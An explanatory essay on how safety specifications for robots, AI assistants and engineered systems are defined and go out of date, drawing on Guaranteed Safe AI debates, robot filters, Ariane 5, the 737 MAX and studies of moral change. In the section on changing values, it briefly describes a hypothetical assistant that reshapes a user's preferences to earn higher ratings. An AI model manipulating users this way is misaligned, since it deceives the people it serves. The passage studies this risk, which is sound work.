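Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways a system could learn about needs. Designers can write "factory rules" that apply to everyone. An AI model can learn common sense from its training, such as not putting metal in a microwave. A user can mention a personal need, such as a severe allergy. Or the system can infer a need that the user never mentions, perhaps from signs that a topic distresses them. Only the factory rules resemble a list that engineers finish before the system goes on sale.

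What counts as a failure can also depend on the robot's task. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that sweeps clutter off a table and has to keep objects out of a certain area on one occasion but collect them there on another. *From Words to Safety* (2025) makes a similar point about robots that work around people, where failures often depend on the situation and the user's preferences, and so are hard to anticipate. A short list of failures that everyone accepts is realistic for motorway driving, but less so for robots in the home.

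A system that optimises will also find the places where the failure set is slightly too small. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres away from people, but people feel threatened when it comes closer than 1 metre. If it passed people at distances spread evenly between 0.5 and 5.5 metres, it would come too close on a tenth of its passes. But if it takes the shortest permitted route around anyone in its way, it will pass them at 0.5 metres every time. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate when a system optimises strongly.

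### What counts as harm

A general-purpose assistant needs a broader rule than a minimum distance. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They also call harm a "vague predicate" because in borderline cases people disagree about whether someone has been harmed.

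They do point to attempts at a formal definition. One is by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*; Halpern is also a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The definition assigns a utility to each outcome for the person concerned and compares it with a default utility, d, which serves as the baseline. Roughly, an action harmed the person if

- the outcome's utility is below d, and
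- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The word "caused" is hard to define. The usual test is to ask what would have happened otherwise, but it fails in one of the paper's examples. A military drone has to choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps, and it bombs the refugees instead of the rebels. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway, so the refugees would have been no better off without the bomb. Yet the drone plainly harmed them. The definition handles this by allowing some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. The rebels actually killed nobody, and if we keep that fact but remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

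The same device gives a stranger result in another of the paper's examples. A self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its passenger, Bob, needs up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more severely. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0.1 if it hits the vehicle. If the default d is 1, Bob's actual utility is below it. If the model also treats hitting the vehicle as a separate fact, the test can hold fixed that the car didn't hit the vehicle, even when it considers what would have happened had the car driven straight on. Bob would then have been unhurt, so the car counts as having harmed him even though it saved him from a worse injury. With d = 0.5, the car didn't harm him, because his utility is not below the default.

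*Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition and objects that the one by Beckers and colleagues counts some events as harms that we wouldn't want to count. They also have a stricter version, which adds a condition and is much closer to the rival definition.

Beckers and colleagues see the dependence on the default d as an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about. If an AI system overlooks a tumour and the patient dies, the family may compare the result with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital may reply that the system is more accurate overall, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under a policy of using it. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are likewise using different defaults. Identifying these differences helps a court understand the dispute, but a safety proof needs a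 value of d before anything has happened, and it holds only for people who accept that value.

### Forbidding too much

When engineers can't specify the failure set exactly, they can specify a larger set that contains it, which they call conservative over-approximation. The delivery robot's designers don't need to know whether people feel threatened at 0.9 metres or 1.1 metres if they forbid the robot from coming within 2 metres of anyone. Similarly, a world model might predict only that a machine will stay below 50 degrees, which is less precise than predicting 43 degrees but more likely to be true.

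Andrew Dickson, who wrote a critique of formal verification for AI safety, doubts that engineers can model the most serious dangers. One of his examples is proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful. A DNA sequence might do harm as the genome of a new virus, or after someone inserts it into a human cell. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

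One reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. The co-author who answered the critics suggested an over-approximation. A virus has to get into a human cell to infect someone, so it would be enough to compare each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and forbid the virus if any pair could let it in. The co-author acknowledges that this rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and that building a full defence on it is beyond current abilities.

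The reply rebuts the claim that only a simulated body would do, since a cautious rule can replace a precise prediction. But the rule covers only one route to harm. It would miss a virus that kills wheat, as well as Dickson's other example, a dangerous sequence that someone inserts into a cell by other means.

Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, and supports adding formal tools to current practice. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but today's general AI systems to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can produce an over-approximation that is both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. Another reader asked what an over-approximation of human psychology would look like, and how a specification could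 prevent an AI system from exploiting it.

The co-author had already conceded part of this, saying that natural language is too open a domain for the method to suit chatbots, though it suits electrical grids and supply chains well. Many narrow guarantees might still add up to a lot of protection, especially for critical infrastructure. This didn't persuade Hatfield-Dodds, who wanted a working demonstration instead of more papers. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its guarantee were real. That objection is weaker, because a guarantee depends on assumptions about the domain, and a monitor can check whether they still hold.

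Both sides accept that the method suits some closed domains but not open conversation. They disagree about how much of the danger from AI lies in domains that engineers can close. At the cautious extreme, Dalrymple and colleagues mention rules under which an AI system would have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such rules would prevent much harm, but also most useful work.

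### Adding failures in words

Some roboticists have stopped assuming that the failure set is complete when the robot starts work. The robot that Santos and colleagues built begins with a map of walls and furniture, and people then add to its failure set by speaking. If someone says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, draws a box around the matching part of the camera image. The robot uses depth measurements to project the box onto the floor, giving a patch B, and updates the failure set:

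F_new = F_old ∪ B

It then recomputes the unsafe set, starting from the previous solution to save time. In one simulation this took 3 seconds, long enough for the robot to travel 3 metres at top speed. When the instruction came too late, the robot couldn't completely avoid the forbidden area, though it still tried to leave as fast as possible.

The accuracy of the failure set depended on the wording of the command. In a simulated living room with an exercise corner, "Avoid the floormat and weights" produced a failure set with 0.83 times the area of the true one. "Avoid the exercise station" produced one about 4 times too large, covering most of the room. The set from the more precise command must therefore miss at least 17 percent of the true area. The set from the vaguer command might contain all of it, but at least three quarters of what it forbids is harmless floor. Part of the error arises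 because the robot ignores distant parts of an object, which mattered little in practice because it mainly needs information about what is nearby.

Santos and colleagues compared four robot designs in two simulated homes. Only the robot that combined spoken instructions with a safety filter avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas people had named. A robot that received the same instructions but had no filter collided with something in one home and drove over an expensive rug in the other. In a test with a real robot and caution tape, the design with both instructions and filter took 26 seconds to reach its goal, while a robot that cut through the taped area took 18 seconds.

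The update formula can only enlarge the failure set. If someone reports a coffee spill and then cleans it up, that patch of floor stays in the set. A robot that hears many instructions could therefore run out of places to go. The method also relies on a person to notice and mention the hazard.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot that doesn't need people to specify its constraints, because a vision-language model proposes them from images of the scene. In one task, the model recognised a wet-floor sign in four of five trials. In the other trial, it listed a bin and a table as obstacles and reported no hazards, although the sign was visible in the image. The robot therefore never enforced a constraint about the wet floor in that trial.

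### Learning failures from pictures

Some failures are easy to recognise but almost impossible to write as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) studied a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 attempts to handle the bag, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets on the table, and labelled the images that showed a failure. They trained a classifier on these labels to identify the failure set. They trained a second network to predict the results of the robot's actions, and applied reachability analysis to its predictions to estimate when a spill had become inevitable.

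A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from some M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network predicting the bag's motion caused these failures. If so, the robot may have been able to recognise a spill, and the error lay in its domain assumptions. They acknowledge that the system has no formal guarantee, since any of its learned parts may be wrong.

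Simulations by Nakamura and colleagues also show that extra caution can keep a robot from finishing its task. The robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. With one competing filter, making the risk threshold twice as strict reduced the share of attempts that knocked a block over from 28 to 22 percent, but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 4 to 70 percent. With Nakamura and colleagues' own filter, 20 percent of attempts knocked a block over and none were left unfinished. How much caution interferes with the task therefore depends on the quality of the filter as well as the size of the failure set.

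This kind of filter still has a fixed failure set once trained. Agrawal and colleagues let the user choose the failure set after training by supplying a picture of what to avoid. The robot treats any state similar enough to the picture as a failure, using a similarity measure it learned in training.

Agrawal and colleagues use a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. Suppose they have 99 pairs of images that people judge to show the same failure, and want to catch 95 percent of failures. They rank the pairs from most to least similar and set the threshold at the similarity of the 95th pair. A new matching pair then has at least a 95 percent chance of meeting the threshold, provided it comes from the same kind of situation as the others. Aiming for 99 percent would move the threshold to the 99th pair and enlarge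 the failure set, so engineers can choose how much to over-approximate that set. However, the 95 percent guarantee covers only recognising a failure. The robot also has to work out whether it can still avoid one, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that its errors in doing so are small.

### One filter for many instructions

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) describes a single trained filter that takes an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" as input, so the user can change the instruction without retraining the filter or recomputing the unsafe set. The table shows results for two simulated tasks, each with 50 scenes. One version of the filter relied on cameras, and the other received the exact position of every object.

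| Task | Result | No filter | Filter with cameras | Filter with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Scenes with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Scenes with the task completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping a table | Scenes with a forbidden collision | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt wiped away | 62% | 6% | 9% |

The filter reduced collisions in both tasks, but the robot also did much less of its work. In the version shown in the last column, the failure set was an exact formula and the robot knew where everything was, yet it still hit a forbidden object in nearly half of the scenes. Even a perfect failure set doesn't prevent failure if the filter has learned poorly how to stay out of it. In a separate test of the camera version, the robot hit the forbidden object in 26 percent of scenes with familiar objects and 52 percent with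 new ones. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter provides no guarantees.

They trained the filter with exact formulas because vision-language models weren't reliable enough to define the failure set. They had shown 11 of these models 250 images of failures and 250 of harmless states, with an instruction naming the objects to avoid. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95 percent of the harmless states but only 56 percent of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 86 percent of the failures but raised a false alarm for 64 percent of the harmless states. Two models never reported a failure. The test was demanding, because any disturbance of a named object counted as a failure and a single image may not show that an object has moved. Newer models may do better, but a failure set that misses 44 percent of known failures can't support a guarantee.

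Avoiding collisions also doesn't ensure that a robot has understood what people want. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, found that many failed attempts involved no physical safety violation. Some robots moved steadily and safely but handled the wrong object. Confusing two coloured blocks may be only a nuisance, but handing bleach to someone who asked for water could poison them.

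### Where failures are easier to specify

Failures are easier to specify than goals when they are physical, bounded and observable. A collision, for example, is quick to define, almost everyone agrees that it is bad, a sensor can detect it, and a safety margin needs only a few metres of road. Spilled sweets are harder to define, but people can recognise them in a picture, so labelled images can replace a formula.

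Harms that a system can't observe are harder to guard against. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish states that actually violate someone's needs from states that the AI system classifies as possible violations. A driver-assistance system can detect a crash, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may be unable to detect the distress it causes. Their theorem guarantees only that the system stays out of the states it classifies as failures, so it doesn't cover a harm the system can't detect, even if the specification names that harm.

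Other harms depend on meaning or consent. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. An incision is treatment if the patient has agreed to it and assault if not. A safety margin doesn't help here, because no distance separates the acceptable case from the unacceptable one. A surgical robot could be cautious by refusing to operate, but it would then help no patients.

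Over-approximation also forbids more acceptable behavior when the causal chain leading to harm is long. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a chatbot telling a child to put a bowl in the microwave. The child may choose a metal one, but this chain is short, and the chatbot can break it by specifying a microwave-safe bowl. Bad investment advice may ruin someone only years later, after many decisions by other people. A rule against any advice that could contribute to financial ruin would forbid almost all financial advice. To write a narrower rule, engineers would have to know which risks people want to take and what they hope to gain, which is much of what they would need to know to specify the goal.

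## How an engineering specification goes out of date

A specification can go out of date even if people's values never change. People will still agree that the braking car must not hit stopped traffic. But to build the car, engineers turn that general rule into detailed ones, such as "at 20 m/s, brake fully once the gap shrinks to 41 metres". This detailed rule depends on the domain assumption that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². If the brakes wear until they can manage only 4 m/s², a car that obeys the rule exactly will hit the traffic at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h).

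A detailed rule can go out of date in four ways:

- The machine changes, because it wears out or because somebody modifies it. In the HSE's figures, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of a fifth of the incidents.
- The setting changes. The town resurfaces the road with a smoother material, and the same brakes now need 50 metres.
- People reuse the system elsewhere. The manufacturer fits the same controller to a delivery van, which takes longer to stop when it is full.
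- Knowledge improves. New tests show that the brakes lose power when they are hot, which was true all along.

### Drift or late discovery

The hot brakes differ from the other examples because neither the car nor the road has changed. The rule was inadequate from the start, and the engineers have only now found out. Strictly speaking, this is an omission rather than drift, because drift requires a specification that was once adequate. If most surprises are old omissions, engineers should search harder for hazards before a system enters service. But they need to keep checking afterwards if most are drift, since even a perfect search would not prevent it.

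In practice, it is hard to tell whether a fault arose because something changed or because the specification was incomplete from the start. A fault that first appears in a machine's eighth year may have been possible all along. If it had a 5 percent chance of appearing each year, there was a 70 percent chance (0.95⁷) that it would not appear in the first seven. To show that the fault is new, engineers would need to know how the machine would have behaved in the same circumstances on its first day, and they rarely have a record of that. Both explanations can also be true, as when a part wears out and nobody had planned for that.

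### Seven spacecraft

Spacecraft are useful for studying drift because they fly for years, nobody can replace a broken part, and the people who launched them usually want much the same from them throughout. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999, including Galileo, Cassini and two Mars missions that were lost. Operators had filed a report whenever a spacecraft did something they didn't expect, even if it did no harm. Lutz and Mikulski examined how engineers had responded to the 189 post-launch reports in the most critical category.

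In 145 cases the engineers changed something other than the flight software, such as a procedure, a document or the software on the ground. The other 44 concerned the flight software:

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct the code only | 15 |
| Add a new requirement | 11 |
| Correct the design logic | 9 |
| Correct an earlier faulty patch | 2 |
| Send an emergency command prepared in advance | 1 |
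| Leave the fault, because of cost and schedule | 1 |
| Unclassified, for lack of information | 5 |

None of the 11 new requirements corrected an earlier one. Seven dealt with rare events. Three of these events caused overflows, including one in which a unit and its backup both failed and the message queue filled up. In a fourth, debris temporarily prevented a spacecraft from working out its position. The other four made the software compensate for the hardware. One dealt with a damaged solar panel that couldn't deploy as planned. Another let the software switch a failed component back on if its two backups were in a worse state.

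Lutz and Mikulski conclude that the problem was missing requirements, which were hard to foresee. Their result supports the view that new requirements after launch came mainly from late discovery and change rather than bad drafting. It doesn't show that the original requirements were correct when first written. Lutz's earlier study of Voyager and Galileo found many misunderstood requirements during testing, and Lutz and Mikulski suggest that testing had removed most such errors before launch.

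The descriptions are short, but they suggest that little of this was drift. The damaged panel and the failed component are changes in the machine. However, another of the four hardware cases involved electrical noise in sensors near an antenna, which had presumably been there since launch. Most of the seven rare events also look like omissions that only mattered once particular circumstances arose. Lutz and Mikulski acknowledge that the cases are hard to sort. They cite a scheme that separates requirements that change with the environment from those that emerge as people understand a system better, and note that some of their cases fit both.

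Eleven cases are also very few. If one in ten of all such changes were a correction, a sample of 11 would still contain none about 31 percent of the time. Any of the five unclassified cases could have been a correction. The sample is also uneven across missions. Lutz and Mikulski's *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* describes a slightly larger set of 199 anomalies from the same spacecraft, and two of the seven missions account for 120 of them.

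The count of 11 leaves out new requirements that engineers met without changing the flight software. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, found seven more of these among the 189 anomalies. In one case, sending two streams of data at once had caused a problem, so the team wrote a procedure to send only one at a time. A procedure is cheaper and less risky than changing software on a distant spacecraft, but it works only while the operators remember it. Lutz and Mikulski point out that on a seven-year flight to Saturn, some of the people who know it will leave. A requirement that exists only as a procedure can therefore stop being followed even though it is still in the manual.

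### Ariane 5

Reuse is the clearest cause of an outdated specification because engineers can compare the old setting with the new one. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to navigation software that had worked on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

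Part of this software aligned the navigation unit before lift-off. Its results were meaningless once the rocket was moving, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let controllers restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, as they did in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the team kept it "for commonality reasons".

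The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Suppose, for illustration, that this value was proportional to horizontal speed and peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, leaving more than a threefold margin. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the value would have been on course to reach 50,000 when it overflowed.

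The specification required a navigation unit to shut itself down after any such error. This makes sense if hardware fails at random and a healthy backup can take over, but the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

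An engineer could have given a sound proof that the value would never overflow on Ariane 4. That proof would not have applied to Ariane 5, because Ariane 4's trajectory would have been one of its domain assumptions. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against it. The Board found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

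The original design also contributed to the accident. Its designers had identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin, but the Board found that they hadn't fully analysed how the one that overflowed might behave after lift-off. The omission was more than ten years old, but it became dangerous only when the rocket changed, because Ariane 4's trajectory had kept the value small.

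The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, check it against the limits of the equipment, and review the documents that justify the code as carefully as the code itself. This is good advice for any reused system, because engineers can copy code without the explanation of why it was safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A specification can also go out of date before a system enters service. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push its nose up when it flies at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A faulty reading from one sensor could set it off, as happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

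The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), states that MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of aviation authorities (JATR), reports that Boeing also assumed in the safety case that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction.

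A short calculation shows how the two are connected. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so a single activation would have moved it this far:

| Pilot stops the movement after | With the 0.6° limit | With the 2.5° limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| 8 seconds | 0.6° | 2.2° |
| 10 seconds or more | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped by itself after about 2 seconds, so a pilot's slow reaction would not have changed how far the stabiliser moved. The new limit made reaction time matter a great deal. The comparison is rough, because a given stabiliser movement has less effect when the aircraft is flying slowly. But it shows that changing one part of a system can make an old assumption about another part much more important.

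The assumption was wrong. On the first accident flight, the captain pulled back on the control column in less than 2 seconds, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds before he used the electric switches that reverse the movement. MCAS could also activate again 5 seconds after the pilots released those switches, and it did so more than 20 times. By the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, although the regulations allow at most 75, and only briefly. A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

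*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains why Boeing's tests hadn't revealed this. The simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In the accidents, that sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, which competed for the pilots' attention. KNKT adds that Boeing had considered repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because it assumed that the pilots would fully reverse each one.

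Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it didn't have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis or a fault tree analysis. Official accounts differ on how far Boeing reconsidered this rating. NTSB notes that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 and left the rating unchanged. KNKT found that the simulator tests covered only the 0.6-degree limit. Boeing may therefore have reviewed the rating, but the tests omitted the other alarms. JATR also found that Boeing hadn't updated some certification documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, to describe the expanded function.

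News of the change also did not reach everyone who needed it. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data FAA* (2020), test pilots at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes an FAA official who, believing MCAS was "still as originally designed", agreed to remove it from the flight manual.

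The assumption about reaction time was much older than MCAS. Boeing had taken it from FAA guidance that allows 1 second to recognise a fault and 3 seconds to react. JATR traced the 3 seconds back to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no studies that supported the figures. The number stayed the same even as automation became more reliable and pilots had less reason to watch it so closely.

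### Why outdated assumptions survive

Boeing's old assumptions lasted even though its engineers knew how to update a document. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation moving within a space that has three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, the work becomes too much for its staff; and if it crosses the third, it has an accident. Managers push away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push away from overwork by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the accident boundary.

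The first two boundaries are easy to notice because managers see the accounts every month and staff know when they are tired. The third is very hard to notice, particularly in a system with several layers of protection, where removing one usually has no immediate effect. Suppose a maintenance team skips a check and raises the yearly chance of an accident from 0.1 to 2 percent. The risk is now 20 times higher, but the next year still has a 98 percent chance of passing without an accident, which would make the shortcut look harmless. The written procedure still requires the check, and a safety proof may still depend on it.

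The 737 MAX fits this account quite well. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, so it had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. JATR found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. It also found that the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff for a Boeing organisation of about 1,500. The Ariane accident fits less well, because there is little sign of a gradual slide. The team decided in 1992 to leave the real navigation units out of its full flight simulations, but it gave technical reasons that the Board considered valid.

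A serious weakness of Rasmussen's model is that nobody can locate the accident boundary until an organisation has crossed it. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find a series of small compromises and describe them as a path to the boundary. Investigators rarely study organisations that made similar compromises without an accident, so it is hard to know how much the compromises mattered.

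The model also doesn't easily explain how an industry can stay safe under cost pressure. Airlines have been under pressure to cut costs for decades, yet JATR's introduction gives a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Rasmussen could reply that the model allows for regulators and safety campaigns that push in the opposite direction. But if the model can explain organisations becoming either safer or more dangerous, it can't be used to predict which will happen at a given company. It is more useful as a reason to check whether people still do what a safety case assumes they do.

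### Driverless cars on changing roads

Roads change much faster than rockets or cockpits. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

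A lane that is safe at noon may be full of workers at midnight. The rule against driving into a closed lane stays the same, but a list of closed lanes can go out of date within hours. If the cars relied on such a list, the incident was drift. If the designers had never considered what a row of patrol cars across the road might mean, it was an omission. The specification may also have covered both situations and the software failed to follow it. These explanations call for different remedies, even though the cars would have behaved the same way.

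Waymo's earlier recalls were similarly varied. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars because the software had driven some of them into gates and chains at low speed. Gates and chains are not new, so this was probably an old weakness that was discovered late. In December 2025 it announced another recall because its cars had broken an existing, valid traffic law against passing stopped school buses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports two more recalls, one of which had no fix at the end of November.

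The cars can have these problems and still be safer on average than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune also reports, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But this average mostly reflects ordinary driving, so a rule can fail in a rare situation, as one did in the Cruise crash, without changing the average much. A recall can correct such a rule in every car with one software update, but a mistake in the update can also reach every car.

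### When only knowledge changes

In cryptography, a guarantee can expire even though the system and its physical surroundings stay the same. Cryptographers often prove that an encryption method is secure by showing that anyone who could break it could also solve a certain mathematical problem. In the notation W, S ⊢ R, the difficulty of that problem belongs to W. Cryptographers usually believe the problem is difficult because many experts have failed to find a fast solution, not because anyone has proved that none exists.

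Suppose the best known attack on a cipher needs 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 11 trillion years. If a mathematician finds a method that needs only 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would finish in 14 days. The security proof would still be valid and the software would be unchanged, but the cipher would no longer protect against an attacker with that computer.

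On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery valid and that the affected algorithms are in use now.

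The companies haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't yet tell which assumptions failed or by how much. Some widely used ciphers have no proof linking them to a well-known hard problem, and people trust them mainly because they have resisted attack. With or without such a proof, confidence depended on what people had failed to discover, and AI systems have now discovered more than people had.

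This also complicates the distinction between drift and late discovery. If a fast attack exists, it always existed, so the claim that the mathematical problem was hard was false from the beginning. The hot brakes were just as dangerous before anyone tested them, but a cipher is in little danger from an attack nobody knows, and the danger rises when somebody finds it. When a system has to withstand an intelligent opponent, what people know is part of the setting, so a discovery can change the setting as much as a new road surface does.

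Replacing the cipher doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The attacker may have taken them years ago and kept them until a method of reading them appeared. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX until Boeing had corrected MCAS, but nobody can recall a stolen message. If a medical record has to stay private for 50 years, the mathematical assumption that protects it must hold for all 50, even if the hospital changes its software next week.

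## When people's values and preferences change

A braking rule or a cipher can go out of date while people still want exactly what they wanted before. But what people want can change too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. There are at least four possible explanations:

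- She is tired and hungry, and tomorrow she would give the opposite answer (noise).
- She has thought about it and decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live a little longer (a considered change of mind).
- The people around her have become more relaxed about diet, and she has picked up their attitude (a change in social norms).
- The assistant has spent months soothing her worries, because contented users give it higher ratings (a change the system caused).

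Alice types the same words in all four cases. Most people would want the assistant to ignore noise and follow a considered change of mind. A change in norms is harder to judge, because norms can get better or worse. If the assistant itself caused the change, Alice's satisfaction is poor evidence that it has served her well. To keep a specification up to date, engineers therefore need to know why people's answers have changed.

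### Changed answers within two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people contradict their own moral judgements. Participants chose which of two imaginary kidney patients should get the only available kidney. They read eight facts about each patient, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, the time on the waiting list, past drinking and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these choices and included six cases twice, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

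Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only this group. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. The rate was lowest when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

On the least stable cases, participants departed from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, which is more than half the rate expected from random guessing. Each participant saw a repeated case 6 to 10 times. Someone who answered by tossing a coin that many times would depart from their usual answer about 34 to 38 percent of the time, rather than 50 percent, because the "usual" answer is whichever one they gave more often.

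Keswani and colleagues argue that people's changes of answer were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult and when they weighed more facts. But noise could also cause more changes on difficult cases. If the importance someone gives to each fact varies randomly from day to day, that variation will change close decisions much more often than clear ones.

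The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). People with stable answers tended to rely increasingly on the fact they considered most important. This may be because they were getting tired, in which case a designer should prefer their earlier answers, or because practice helped them work out what they thought, in which case the later answers are the better guide. Choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Keswani and colleagues want future studies to collect people's reasons as well.

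Unstable answers also make people harder for an AI system to predict. The researchers compared the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with the 147 who were stable on both measures. A small neural network trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2, an old language model, trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer to a case 20 percent of the time at random, even a perfect model will be wrong 20 percent of the time.

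The sessions spanned two weeks at most, so the study can't show long-term moral change. Participants had little time to rethink whether a violent past should count against a patient, and a society's norms take far longer to change. The participants were also laypeople deciding imaginary cases. Still, an engineer who asks people only once gets an imprecise picture of their values, even if nobody has changed their mind.

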